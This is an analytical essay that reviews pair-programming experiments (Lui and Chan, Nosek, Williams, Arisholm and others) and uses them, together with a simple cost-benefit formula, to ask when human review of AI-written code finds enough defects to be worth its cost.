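# When a second reviewer finds more software defects: the pair-programming evidence and human review of AI-written code

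## Why a second reviewer might help, and what it costs

In pair programming, two programmers work together on one task at one computer. The driver types while the navigator checks each line as it appears and thinks ahead about the design, and they swap roles often. In code review, a second person reads the author's finished change and reports problems before the team accepts it. The author usually submits the change as a pull request, which is a proposal to change a shared code base.

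Advocates of pair programming and of human review of AI-written code argue that a second person catches defects, meaning faults that make the code behave differently from what its author intended, but this takes up that person's time. Experiments on pair programming go back to the 1990s, and a rule of thumb has developed alongside them that a second programmer is worth having on unfamiliar and difficult work but not on simple work. The rule dates from when people wrote the code. AI systems now write much of it and people check it, so a team deciding which changes a person should review has reason to ask whether the rule still applies.

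### How much code AI writes, and who checks it

AI developers report the highest shares of AI-written code. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's code base as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

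The numbers are lower elsewhere. DX, a company that measures developer productivity, asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code AI had written, and the average for the first quarter of 2026 was about 30%. Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals and got an average of 42% for 2025, though its question also included code that AI had "significantly assisted". These figures count different things, and the two from surveys rely on respondents' own estimates. EconoTimes points out that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Still, AI seems to write most new code at Anthropic and Google and a substantial part of it at many other companies.

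The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but reading code has not sped up to match. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the real gain. It expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from Jellyfish, a platform that companies use to track their engineers' activity, to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all. In the August version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, coding agents (tools that carry out whole tasks semi-autonomously) raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by resolved items in the firms' task lists, did not rise significantly. They attribute the gap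 to review. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

A November update adds data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the new estimates: pull requests rose by 35.7%, resolved items by 13.7% (a result of borderline significance), and the time from submission to approval by 56.1%. Firms also moved people from coding to review, with coding labour falling by 22.7% and review labour rising by 43.4%. Review labour rose more than pull requests did, so reviewers do not seem to have coped by skimming. Woodruff reasonably cautions that companies willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

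In the same update, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews, which may help explain why hiring does not easily relieve the shortage. If reviewing requires that familiarity, capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system, and a new recruit understands none of it at first.

Other evidence points the same way. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that large gains in writing code shrink before the software reaches users. It estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of only 0.25, which means that more AI effort is a poor replacement for missing human effort. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026, and the median respondent spent six to ten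 hours a week reviewing. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of AI code review sponsored that survey, so its figure deserves less weight than the records from Jellyfish.

### Quality, duration and effort

Claims about a second programmer usually concern quality, time or cost, and it helps to fix what each of these means.

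Quality can mean few defects, readable code, or a design that is easy to change later. Most pair-programming experiments measure it as correctness, the share of solutions or test cases that come out right. Correctness is an imperfect proxy for defects, since a program can pass every test and still contain a fault that no test covers. For a reviewer, the corresponding measure is the detection rate, the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds. Newman and colleagues list knowledge transfer, team awareness and shared ownership of the code as aims of code review alongside defect detection, and a detection rate measures none of these other aims.

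Duration is the time from the start of a task to its end. Effort is the total number of person-hours spent, so a pair's effort is twice its duration. Suppose one programmer needs ten hours for a task and a pair needs six. The pair cuts the duration by 40% but spends twelve person-hours instead of ten, which is 20% more effort. The same result can therefore support both the claim that pairs are much faster and the claim that they take more effort. The relative effort of pairs is the percentage by which a pair's person-hours exceed those of one programmer doing the same task. It is zero when the pair takes half as long as the single programmer.

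Code review can add more to duration than to effort. A reviewer who spends one hour on that ten-hour change brings the total effort to eleven hours. If the change first waits two days in a queue, the wait adds two days to the duration but nothing to the effort.

Neither measure has a fixed relation to defects. A pair that finishes in five hours uses no more person-hours than one programmer working for ten, but may leave as many faults in the code. A pair that takes eight hours uses six more person-hours than the lone programmer, which is well worth it if the pair removes a fault that would have taken a week to trace. An experiment that measures effort saved is therefore not evidence about defects found, or vice versa.

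### The popular claim and the conditions it runs together

The usual claim is that pairs spend more person-hours than single programmers but produce code with fewer defects. Pairing is said to help most on tasks that the programmers do not fully understand before they begin and on challenging tasks that call for creativity, and to help novices more than experts. It is also said to lower productivity on simple tasks that the pair already understands. Those who repeat these claims tend to cite an experiment in which programmers wrote the same program four times, and another in which professional consultants worked on an easier or a harder system.

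At least four conditions are hard to separate here. Author's familiarity is how well the code's writer, human or AI, already knows this kind of task. Reviewer's familiarity is how well the reviewer knows the code base and the problem. Task difficulty is how complex the task or system is, regardless of whether anyone has seen it before. Programmer experience is the general skill a person carries from one job to the next.

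A task's difficulty, a programmer's familiarity with the code and tools, and their overall experience don't always go together. A payroll calculation with forty legal exceptions is still difficult for the person who has maintained it for ten years, and a form with two fields is easy even for someone new to the tools. A senior engineer in her first week is experienced but doesn't know the codebase, while a junior colleague may have written the module she is reading.

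Pair programming tends to hide the difference between the author's familiarity and the reviewer's. Both partners usually start the task together, so what is new to one is often new to the other, and it makes sense to call a task "unfamiliar to the pair." In code review, the task can be unfamiliar to the author while the code is familiar to the reviewer. The best reviewer for a newcomer's change, for example, may be someone who knows the module thoroughly.

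An AI author can widen the gap between the author's and the reviewer's familiarity with a task, in either direction. The model's training data may include thousands of similar tasks, while the reviewer is seeing the technique for the first time. Or the task may depend on conventions of a private code base that the reviewer knows well and the model has to infer from a few files. People can't apply a rule that recommends a second person for "unfamiliar tasks" unless they know who must find the task unfamiliar.

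### What one more review is worth

A small calculation keeps these conditions apart. Let q be the chance that a change contains a defect when the review begins, p the chance that the reviewer finds the defect if it is there, L the loss if it gets through, and c the cost of the review. Without the review, the expected loss is q × L. With it, the defect gets through only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected loss falls to q × (1 − p) × L, and the team has paid c. The difference between the two is the marginal value of the review:

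q × p × L − c

The review is worth doing when the result is positive. The calculation assumes that there is at most one defect, that finding it prevents the whole loss, and that a false alarm matters only for the time it wastes, which is included in c. It also ignores what the reviewer learns by reading the code. L and c must be in the same unit, here hours of work, for the subtraction to make sense, although some losses, such as a leak of customers' data, are hard to convert into hours.

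The first example is a change for a routine task, again with invented numbers. One in twenty such changes has a defect, so q is 0.05. A reviewer finds the defect 60% of the time. A missed defect takes 20 hours to trace and repair, and the review takes half an hour. The review therefore saves an expected 0.05 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.6 hours and takes 0.5 hours, a net gain of 0.1 hours.

On a hard task, defects might be eight times as common (q = 0.4), but the code is also harder to read, so the reviewer finds the defect only 30% of the time and needs two hours. The review prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 2.4 hours, for a net gain of 0.4 hours. This is more than the second person adds on the easy task, which fits the popular claim. If the reviewer doesn't know this part of the system and would find the defect only 10% of the time, the review prevents an expected loss of only 0.8 hours and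 still takes two hours, for a net loss of 1.2 hours.

| Task | q | p | L (hours) | c (hours) | Loss prevented (hours) | Value of review (hours) | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.05 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 0.4 | 0.3 | 20 | 2 | 2.4 | +0.4 | 0.25 |
| Hard, reviewer unfamiliar with the code | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.25 |

The break-even detection rate p is c ÷ (q × L), which on the hard task is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. Review is worth doing there only if the reviewer catches more than one in four defects. Difficulty alone does not determine whether review is worthwhile. It raises q, which favours review, but it may also lower p and raise c, which count against it.

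The effects of familiarity are easier to separate than those of experience, though familiarity alone does not settle whether a second reviewer helps. An author who knows the task well should leave fewer defects, which mainly lowers q. A reviewer who knows the code should find more of them in less time, which raises p and lowers c. Experience may affect q, or p and c, depending on whether the author or the reviewer has it. The way a change is presented to the reviewer also matters. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the correctness of a pull request from its reviewability, meaning whether it gives enough context, evidence and accountable human engagement for a reviewer to work productively. A correct change that comes without a rationale or test evidence can still take a lot of work to check, in which case q is low and c is high.

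The term c should also reflect the shortage of reviewers. The examples count an hour of review as one hour, which is right only if the reviewer had nothing more valuable waiting. When there is a queue, an hour spent on one change delays another by an hour. If w is the true value of a reviewer's hour, the routine review yields 0.6 − 0.5w and the hard one, with p at 0.3, yields 2.4 − 2w. Both reach zero at w = 1.2 because the numbers chosen give the hard task four times the benefit and four times the review time. The hard review looked four times as valuable, but the two are worth the same per hour of reviewer time.

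The formula also applies to pair programming, but p and c change meaning. Because the second programmer can prevent defects as well as find them, p becomes the chance that the pair avoids or catches a defect that a lone programmer would have left in. The term c becomes the pair's combined effort minus the lone programmer's, which is two hours in the ten-hour example above. It is negative if the pair finishes in less than half the time. An experiment that only times its participants can therefore estimate c, but not q or p.

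## Writing the same program four times: the experiment behind the familiarity claim

The claim that pairing wastes effort on familiar tasks rests largely on an experiment by Lui and Chan (2006), of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. In *Pair programming productivity*, they set out to explain why three earlier experiments had produced different estimates of how much effort pairs need. Pairs used about 42% more person-hours than programmers working alone ("solos") in the first experiment. In the second, they began at 60% more and fell to 15% more, and in the third they used about 100% more.

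### Three experiments that disagreed

John Nosek of Temple University published the first experiment in 1998. He gave 15 professional programmers, ten in pairs and five working alone, 45 minutes to write a program for a stock-trading firm, according to Temple University's *TWO HEADS ARE BETTER THAN ONE* (1997). The program had to run a consistency check on a database, look for errors in the resulting log and email a warning if it found any. Most of this should have been straightforward, but the programmers had no experience with the consistency check. Two graders gave the pairs an average of 5.6 out of 6 for functionality and 2.0 out of 2 for readability, compared with 4.2 and 1.4 for the programmers working alone.

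The pairs took 30.2 minutes on average and the solos 42.6. Each pair therefore spent 60.4 person-minutes, 42% more than a solo programmer. Some accounts give 60% instead. In *The Effects of Pair-Programming on Performance in an Introductory Programming Course*, McDowell, Werner and colleagues report 60 programmer-minutes for pairs against 42 for solos, so someone may have misread minutes as a percentage. They add that Nosek left out debugging time. The solos' average is also close to the 45-minute limit. If some of them ran out of time, the average time they needed was longer than 42.6 minutes, and the 42% is too high.

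In *Strengthening the Case for Pair Programming* (2000), Williams, Kessler and colleagues reported an experiment with 41 advanced students at the University of Utah. Thirteen worked alone and 28 in pairs, with the same mix of high, average and low grades in both groups. Over six weeks they wrote four web programs that read and updated a database. They logged their own hours, and a teaching assistant ran automated tests on their programs. The pairs used 60% more person-hours on the first program and about 15% more on the second and third. Data-entry problems spoiled the times for the fourth. The pairs' programs passed 86% to 94% of the tests, while the programs written alone passed 70% to 78%.

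All 28 students in pairs had said beforehand that they were interested in pairing, so enthusiasm may explain part of their success. They also worked at home. As Lui and Chan point out, nobody knows how consistently the partners worked together, and pairs that divided up an assignment could have finished much sooner.

The third experiment, by Nawrocki and Wojciechowski (2001) at Poznań University of Technology, compared five pairs of students with five students who worked alone but otherwise followed the same method. The exercises were small, such as computing a mean and a standard deviation or counting the lines in a program. The students resubmitted each program until it passed every acceptance test. Pairs and solo students took about equally long on the first three programs, so the pairs used about twice the person-hours. On the fourth, the pairs took 3.5 hours and the solo students 4.3,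 so the pairs used only 63% more person-hours. Nawrocki attributed the smaller gap to the solo students having misunderstood the requirements.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | When a program was finished | Relative effort of pairs | Quality, pairs v. solos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nosek | 15 professionals (5 pairs, 5 solos) | One database script | Within 45 minutes, at whatever quality | 42% | Functionality 5.6 v. 4.2 out of 6 |
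| Williams and colleagues | 41 students (14 pairs, 13 solos) | Four web programs | When the students handed it in | 60%, then 15% | 86–94% v. 70–78% of tests passed |
| Nawrocki and Wojciechowski | 15 students (5 pairs, 5 solos) | Four small exercises | When it passed every test | 100% on the first three | Equal by design |

The 100% figure is uncertain. Nawrocki, Jasiński and colleagues (2005), in *Pair Programming vs. Side-by-Side Programming*, summarise the first results from Poznań as a 20% saving in time and about 60% more effort, which matches the fourth program rather than the first three. Nosek's result is also uncertain. Müller (2005), in *Two controlled experiments concerning the comparison of pair programming to peer review*, notes that the difference in time between Nosek's pairs and solo programmers was not statistically significant.

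Müller also argues that a fair comparison has to fix either the time or the correctness of the programs, because otherwise a programmer who stops testing early looks efficient. The Utah solos handed in programs that failed more tests. Williams and colleagues say that bringing those programs up to the pairs' standard would have taken the solos longer than the pairs had needed, but they did not test this. If they are right, the Utah pairs would have used even less programmer time relative to the solos at equal correctness, and the disagreement with Poznań would be wider than the percentages show.

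Lui and Chan thought the kind of problem probably explained most of the disagreement. Nosek and Williams had set more challenging problems than Nawrocki, whose exercises left little for a second person to contribute. But Lui and Chan offered this explanation after the fact, and the three experiments differed in many other ways. None of them had formally checked whether the participants had written similar programs before. Lui and Chan also credit Nosek with the point that two less experienced programmers can together take on a much more challenging task. In the passage from Nosek's article that Klooster reproduces in *Acm On Collaborative Programming*, Nosek presents this as a question raised by the results, not as a finding.

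### The repeated-program design

Programmers differ in speed by a factor of ten or more, according to Nawrocki and colleagues. An ordinary comparison of pairs and solo programmers therefore needs many participants to average out these differences, as Lui explains in *Pair programming for software development and for the management of inexperienced programmers*. Lui and Chan instead followed the same people as they wrote the same program repeatedly. They first tried this in 2002–2003 with one pair and one solo programmer, chosen from 63 candidates, who wrote the program eight times.

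In 2005, they recruited participants for the main experiment from a class of 40 part-time master's students who had full-time programming jobs. They used a 50-question aptitude test to form eight groups of three people with similar scores. Each group chose which two members would work as a pair and which one would work alone. The participants had no formal experience of pairing, so they first practised on the Tower of Hanoi, a standard programming puzzle.

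They then wrote a warehouse system in which the goods that arrive first leave first. It had to handle deliveries, withdrawals, reserved stock, storage bins and returns. Lui and Chan had simplified the requirements so that the program could be written in one weekend. Each pair and each solo programmer wrote it once on each of four weekends and recorded their own time. Every program had to pass the same 50 tests, which covered the requirements and error handling.

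The researchers then calculated the relative effort of pairs:

relative effort = (2 × pair's time − solo's time) ÷ solo's time × 100%

In the first round, solo programmers took 637 minutes on average and pairs took about 410. A pair therefore spent about 2 × 410 = 820 person-minutes, 29% more than a solo programmer. This extra effort rose to 57% in the second round, 69% in the third and 91% in the fourth.

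| Round | Solo's time (min) | Pair's time (min) | Time saved by pairing (min) | Extra person-minutes | Relative effort, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 636 | 410 | 226 | 184 | 29% |
| 2 | 406 | 320 | 86 | 234 | 57% |
| 3 | 334 | 281 | 53 | 229 | 69% |
| 4 | 285 | 274 | 11 | 264 | 91% |

The times in the table are averages of the individual results in the paper's appendix, so they differ slightly from the published ones. With these averages, the relative effort in the fourth round is 93% rather than the published 91%.

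By the fourth round, the pairs' lead had shrunk from almost four hours to 11 minutes, because the solo programmers had cut their time by 55% and the pairs by only 33%. Pairing took about 3.1 more person-hours than working alone in the first round and 4.4 more in the fourth, an increase of 44%. Relative effort, which is this extra time as a percentage of the solo time, tripled. That exaggerates the change, because much of the tripling came from the drop in solo time. If the extra effort had stayed at its first-round level of 184 minutes, relative effort would still have risen to 64%.

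The averages also hide large differences between the groups. Relative effort for each group, calculated from the same appendix, was:

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 76% | 53% | 95% |
| B | 28% | 27% | 62% | 119% |
| C | 15% | 73% | 40% | 84% |
| D | 21% | 81% | 92% | 136% |
| E | 60% | 45% | 142% | 58% |
| F | 19% | 92% | 64% | 68% |
| G | 6% | 58% | 124% | 57% |
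| H | 67% | 38% | 73% | 119% |

A value above 100% means that the pair took longer than the solo programmer even in elapsed time, which happened in two groups in the third round and three in the fourth. The average rose steadily from 29% to 91%, but only group D's value rose in every round.

The overall rise is better supported. Relative effort was higher in the fourth round than in the first in seven of the eight groups, and in group E it barely changed. If rises and falls were equally likely, seven or more rises out of eight would happen about 3.5% of the time. Lui and Chan report no significance test of their own. Two very slow solos, in groups B and C, account for 44% of all solo time in the first round, but relative effort still rises without those two groups, from 35% to 89%.

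### Fifty tests and no count of defects

Lui and Chan required every program to pass the 50 tests to keep quality constant. This meets Müller's condition for a fair comparison of times, but it also means the finished programs could not differ on the experiment's only measure of correctness. The researchers could have counted how many tests each program failed at the first attempt, but they report no such count.

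Defects may still have affected the times. Participants kept working until they had repaired whatever the tests caught, so a pair that made fewer mistakes would have finished sooner. Some of the 226 minutes that pairs saved in the first round may have come from making fewer mistakes and some from settling on a design faster, but the times don't show how much each contributed. A fault that none of the 50 tests covered would not have affected the times.

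In Poznań, Nawrocki and Wojciechowski counted how often students had to resubmit a program. On the first three exercises, pairs averaged 3.6, 0.1 and 1.0 resubmissions, and students working alone averaged 3.4, 0.1 and 1.6. This measure is crude, since one resubmission can fix one fault or ten, but it at least concerns mistakes rather than programming time.

Lui and Chan draw two principles from their experiment. The first is that a pair is much more productive, and can produce a better and more maintainable solution, when the problem is new to it. The results support the claim about productivity but not the one about quality, because the experiment held quality constant. The second principle is that a pair's productivity can drop substantially when it has done the same task before and still remembers it. Lui and Chan state that this principle does not address any change in software quality.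 The experiment therefore should not be cited to show that a second programmer finds little to correct on familiar work, because it did not measure that.

They also say that their results favour pairing on "challenging" problems, meaning those that need more sophisticated algorithms. But the warehouse program was equally complex all four times and only the participants' familiarity with it changed, so the experiment provides no evidence about task difficulty.

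The paper's subtitle, "Novice–novice vs. expert–expert", can be misleading in a similar way. Every participant was a working programmer from the start, and over four weekends they became experts on one warehouse system. Höfer, by contrast, directly compared novice pair programmers with expert ones. The expert pairs wrote tests that covered more of the code, but they were slower, so someone who had only timed them would have concluded that expertise made pairs worse.

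### How far the result extends

The sample was small, with eight pairs and eight solo programmers, and the participants kept their own records. Nearly all the times in the appendix are multiples of ten minutes, which suggests that people estimated them. Each group also decided who worked alone, so the solo programmers may have been people who were good at solo work. That could overstate the effort pairing takes relative to solo work, but it would not easily explain why that relative effort rose from round to round.

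Inexperience at pairing is a more interesting weakness, because it should have pushed the results the other way. People new to pairing waste time at first. Williams and colleagues saw the relative effort fall from 60% to 15% as their students got used to it. In *Effects of Pair Programming at the Development Team Level*, Vanhanen and Lassenius found the same pattern in a much smaller comparison of two teams that paired and two that did not, each building the same casino system over 400 hours. The pairing teams spent 107% more effort on the first four features and 5% less on the next six. If Lui and Chan's pairs were also getting better at pairing, their relative effort should have fallen. It rose anyway, so the effect of familiarity with the program may be stronger than the averages suggest.

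The casino project also shows that being familiar with a system is different from being familiar with a task. Its teams got to know their system better over time, yet pairing came to take less effort. Each feature was still a new task for them, whereas Lui and Chan's participants already knew the whole solution. Knowing a code base well may not make pairing wasteful if the next change still takes some thought.

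Writing the same program again is an extreme kind of familiarity. Lui and Chan found that participants kept much the same design in each version and changed only details such as naming and the order of statements. By the fourth round, most of the remaining work was probably typing and testing, and two people who share a keyboard cannot type faster than one. Lui and Chan acknowledge that nobody writes the same program twice in exactly the same way, but point out that programmers solve many similar problems. Even so, a developer who builds a second warehouse system for a different customer still has decisions to make. She is probably somewhere between the first round and the fourth, and the experiment doesn't show where. When Nawrocki and colleagues compared two styles of pairing over two days, they set a new assignment on the second day because repeating the first one would have distorted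 the comparison.

Other evidence supports the idea that pairs save time mainly on design. Programmers told Williams and colleagues that they considered joint analysis and design critical but sometimes split up for routine coding, which they found more effective to do alone. *The effect of pairs in program design tasks* (Lui, Chan and Nosek, 2008) reports that pairs of full-time professionals significantly outperformed solos on problem solving and algorithm design tasks that involved no coding. If a partner helps mainly with design, the benefit should shrink once the design is settled, even if the programmers have never written that exact program before.

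### What this predicts about supervising routine AI work

When both partners in the experiment already knew the solution, the second person's hours saved almost no time. This supports the prediction that a developer who follows an AI agent step by step through a routine change won't get it finished any sooner, and that all of the developer's hours will be extra work. The 91% figure does not apply to work with an AI agent, because it depends on two people sharing a keyboard and working at human speed.

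The experiment measured only c in the formula q × p × L − c. This is the extra effort of pairing, which was 3.1 hours in the first round and 4.4 in the fourth. Suppose again that a missed defect leads to 20 hours of extra work. Pairing then saves time overall if q × p, the chance that the second programmer prevents or catches a defect, is above 0.15 in the first round and above 0.22 in the fourth. Familiarity with the program probably lowers q and raises p, but Lui and Chan measured neither. Evidence about quality has to come from other experiments, such as those combined in a later meta-analysis.

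Both partners also became familiar with the program at the same rate, so no condition in the experiment resembles an AI author that knows the task much better or much worse than its reviewer.

Lui and Chan propose that a pair of inexperienced programmers work together on new logic, split up to write parts whose logic they have already worked out together, and then rejoin to review and integrate the results. Each programmer writes familiar code alone, but the other still checks it before it goes into the system.

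## Easy and difficult systems: three experiments on task difficulty

Lui and Chan's experiment could not show whether a second programmer helps more on difficult work or reduces the number of faults. Three other experiments varied the difficulty and let participants hand in faulty work. The largest used professional consultants, hired for a day. The other two, one of them the casino project, used students.

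### One coffee machine, two designs

In *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise*, Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues (2007) compared 99 Java consultants who worked alone with 98 pairs. The 295 consultants came from 29 firms in Norway, Sweden and the UK. Oručević (2009) describes in *Quality definitions and measurements in software engineering experiments on pair programming* how a project manager at each firm rated its consultants as junior, intermediate or senior, as if assigning them to a real project. Partners had the same rating, which gave 25 pairs of juniors, 35 of intermediates and 38 of seniors.

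The consultants modified a Java program of only about 400 lines that runs a coffee vending machine. Wang and Arisholm (2007) gave the same program to students and describe the four changes in *The Effect of Task Order on the Maintainability of Object-Oriented Software*. The first added a coin-return button, and the second added bouillon to the menu. The third made the machine check that it had the ingredients for the chosen drink. The fourth, the hardest, let customers compose their own drink. Each change built on the one before.

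The system came in two versions, which did the same thing for the customer but divided the work differently among their classes (units of code that each hold some data and the operations on it). Arisholm's *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design* lists what each class does. In the "centralised" version, the class for the front panel stores the price and ingredients of every drink and contains the instructions for making it and operating the dispensers. Six other classes do simple jobs such as counting the money. The "delegated" version has 12 classes instead of seven. Its front panel records the customer's choice, coordinates payment and hands the rest to a class for the product, which stores its own price and recipe. The recipe then operates the dispensers, and two further classes keep lists of the available products and dispensers.

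A programmer adding the check for ingredients can find most of the relevant code in one place in the centralised version. In the delegated version, she has to follow the order from the panel to the product, the recipe and the dispensers before she knows where the check belongs. Arisholm argues that inexperienced programmers find this difficult because they understand code by tracing it step by step in their heads, which is harder when the steps lie in many classes. Among students who made the changes in order of difficulty, 69% got the last one right in the centralised version and 25% in the delegated one.

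Experts nevertheless regard the delegated design as the better of the two. *Evaluating the Effect of a Delegated versus Centralized Control Style* (Arisholm and Sjøberg, 2004) reports an earlier experiment that tested this opinion. Senior consultants worked more efficiently on the delegated version than on the centralised one, while less experienced people did worse on it. Wang and Arisholm suggest that experienced programmers recognise structures they have met in other systems. Arisholm and colleagues call the delegated version the more complex system, which it clearly was for juniors, though seniors may have found it easier.

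An automated script tested every solution, and two reviewers independently read the code. A participant's work counted as correct only if all the changes worked and the reviewers found no serious logical error. This criterion is closer to a defect measure than a test score is, because the reviewers could notice faults that the script missed. But it is coarse, since a program with one serious fault counts the same as one with five.

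### Time saved on one system, correctness gained on the other

Across both systems, pairs were 7% more likely than solo programmers to produce a correct solution and took 8% less time, but neither difference was statistically significant. The pairs' effort was 84% higher, a statistically significant difference.

These averages combine two quite different results. On the simple system, pairs took 20% less time than solos, with no significant difference in correctness. On the complex system, pairs had a 48% higher share of correct solutions, with no significant difference in time. The table gives the pairs' results relative to solos at the same level.

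| Consultants | System | Duration | Effort | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Simple | −20% | +60% | −16% |
| All | Complex | +6% | +112% | +48% |
| Juniors | Simple | +4% | +109% | +32% |
| Juniors | Complex | +6% | +112% | +149% |
| Intermediates | Simple | −39% | +22% | −29% |
| Intermediates | Complex | −16% | +68% | +92% |
| Seniors | Simple | −23% | +55% | −13% |
| Seniors | Complex | +8% | +115% | −2% |

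Pairing therefore took more extra effort on the difficult system (112% relative effort) than on the easy one (60%). This contradicts the claim that pairs save time on difficult work. The additional hours gave the consultants a better chance of producing a correct program.

The difference between the results for time and correctness may explain why people summarise the research on difficulty in opposite ways. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) cites a later meta-analysis for the view that pairing helps less as tasks become more complex. In this experiment, the time saved by pairing declined with complexity, but the benefit to correctness did not.

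The published times are only for correct solutions, which complicates the comparison. On the complex system, most junior pairs succeeded, but only about a third of the solo juniors did. Those solo juniors were probably abler than average, so junior pairs may have been faster relative to the average solo junior than the 6% suggests.

The breakdown by expertise is also less certain than the difference between the two systems. According to Oručević, the researchers found that the effect of pairing on correctness depended significantly on the system, but they could not establish that it depended on expertise. The differences among the three levels of expertise are large and plausible, but each figure comes from a small group.

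### What the gains mean as rates

The gap between the juniors' 149% gain and the seniors' 2% loss is partly due to their very different starting levels. On the complex system, 34% of solo juniors, 41% of solo intermediates and 81% of solo seniors produced a correct solution. Even if every senior pair had succeeded, the seniors' gain would have been only about 23%.

Multiplying the solo rates by the published gains gives pair rates of about 85% for juniors (34% × 2.49) and about 79% for both intermediates and seniors. Pairs at all three levels did about equally well, and about as well as a senior working alone. Pairing raised the rate by 51 percentage points for juniors and 38 for intermediates, and lowered it by 2 for seniors.

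These rates give estimates of q and p in the formula q × p × L − c, where q is the chance that a solo programmer's work is faulty and p is the share of those faulty results that pairing prevents. On the complex system, q is 0.66 for juniors and p is 0.51 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.77. For intermediates, q is 0.59 and p is about 0.64. For seniors, q is only 0.19 and p is about zero.

Suppose a solo programmer needs four hours for the changes. A junior pair would spend about 4.5 extra person-hours, so pairing would save time overall if a faulty result takes more than about nine hours to fix. For intermediates, who worked faster in pairs, the threshold is about seven hours. Seniors have no threshold, because pairing added 4.6 hours of work and prevented no faulty results.

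Two-thirds of the juniors and a fifth of the seniors failed on the same delegated program, so a manager who knew only that the system was "complex" could not have predicted whether a second programmer would help. The failure rate of the code's author on similar work is a better guide.

### Pairs against two people working separately

A pair uses two people, so it is natural to ask what the same two people would have achieved separately. If one programmer has a probability s of success, the chance that at least one of two independent programmers succeeds is:

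1 − (1 − s)²

For juniors, the benchmark is 1 − 0.66², or 56%. It is calculated from the rates above, not measured by Arisholm and colleagues.

| Level | One solo correct | Pair correct | At least one of two solos correct | Relative effort of pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 34% | 85% | 56% | 112% |
| Intermediates | 41% | 79% | 65% | 68% |
| Seniors | 81% | 79% | 96% | 115% |

Junior and senior pairs used about as many person-hours as two developers working separately, which is twice as many as one developer uses. Junior pairs beat the two-developer benchmark by 28 percentage points and intermediate pairs beat it by 14, while senior pairs fell 17 points below it.

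The benchmark favours the two separate programmers because it assumes that when only one of them has found the correct solution, somebody recognises it. A team that chose between two juniors' programs at random would be back at 34%. Good tests would help the team choose, unless they missed the fault in the wrong program.

Two juniors could do better together than the better of them alone by combining what each knew, without any unusual insight. A solution counted as correct only if all four changes worked. If one junior got only the last change wrong and another got only the second wrong, both would fail alone, but together they would know enough to get all four right. If the four changes were equally hard and success on one said nothing about success on the next, a solo rate of 34% would correspond to about 76% on each change. Two such people would get a change right 94% of the time if either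 one's knowledge was enough, and all four right 79% of the time. This is close to the 85% that the junior pairs achieved, so pooling partial knowledge could account for most of the gain. The assumptions are too simple, though, since the changes built on each other and the last was the hardest.

The same reasoning makes the seniors' result harder to explain. If a pair always adopted the better partner's solution, senior pairs would have reached at least 96%. Some seniors who would have succeeded alone apparently failed with a partner. They may have distracted each other or settled on the worse idea, and few had practised working in pairs.

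But the groups were small. Only 15 solo juniors worked on the complex system, and if two more of them had succeeded, their rate would have been 47% and the benchmark 72%. About 12 junior pairs and 19 senior pairs worked on it, so one more or one fewer successful pair would change the juniors' rate by about eight points and the seniors' by about five. The comparison supports the view that pairing helped juniors far more than seniors, but it can't establish how far either group was above or below the benchmark.

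*Task Complexity And Effectiveness Of Pair Programming* (Balijepally, 2007) reports a laboratory experiment in which students worked either in pairs or alone, on a task of low or high complexity. Balijepally then randomly grouped the students who had worked alone into "nominal pairs", whose members never worked together, to compare each real pair with the better and the worse member of a nominal pair.

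Real pairs did better than the second-best programmers and about as well as the best ones. *Are Two Heads Better than One for Software Development?*, the journal article on the experiment, reports the same result at both levels of complexity. It found no "assembly bonus", the small-group research term for a group doing better than its best member would alone.

A pair that only matches the better of its two members is still useful. If scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two randomly chosen programmers scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. A manager rarely knows in advance which of two programmers will do better on a given task, and a pair reaches that level without anyone having to know. But if Balijepally's result holds, pairing adds nothing further for a manager who can have both programmers do the task separately and can tell whose work is better.

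On a right-or-wrong measure, the better member of a nominal pair succeeds whenever at least one of the two does, so Balijepally's students matched the same benchmark that the junior consultants seem to have beaten. They did so on both the easy and the hard task. The article describes the students as stand-ins for entry-level programmers on entry-level tasks, so even the harder task may have been easier than the delegated coffee machine. The study also found no difference between pairs and the best solo programmers, but this does not prove that they were equal. The evidence so far suggests that pairs of inexperienced programmers do at least about as well as the better partner would alone, but only the results from one group of juniors suggest that they do better.

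### Solos and pairs tested three years apart

In the experiment with the consultants, the solos and the pairs worked three years apart, which is a more serious weakness than the small groups. According to Arisholm's slides, the 99 solos had taken part in the earlier experiment on the two designs in 2001 and 2002. The 98 pairs worked in 2004 and 2005. Oručević mentions this gap, but also writes that the researchers assigned most consultants at random to work alone or in pairs. A random draw cannot have decided who took part in which year. Arisholm calls the design a quasi-experiment, meaning that the groups did not come from a single random assignment.

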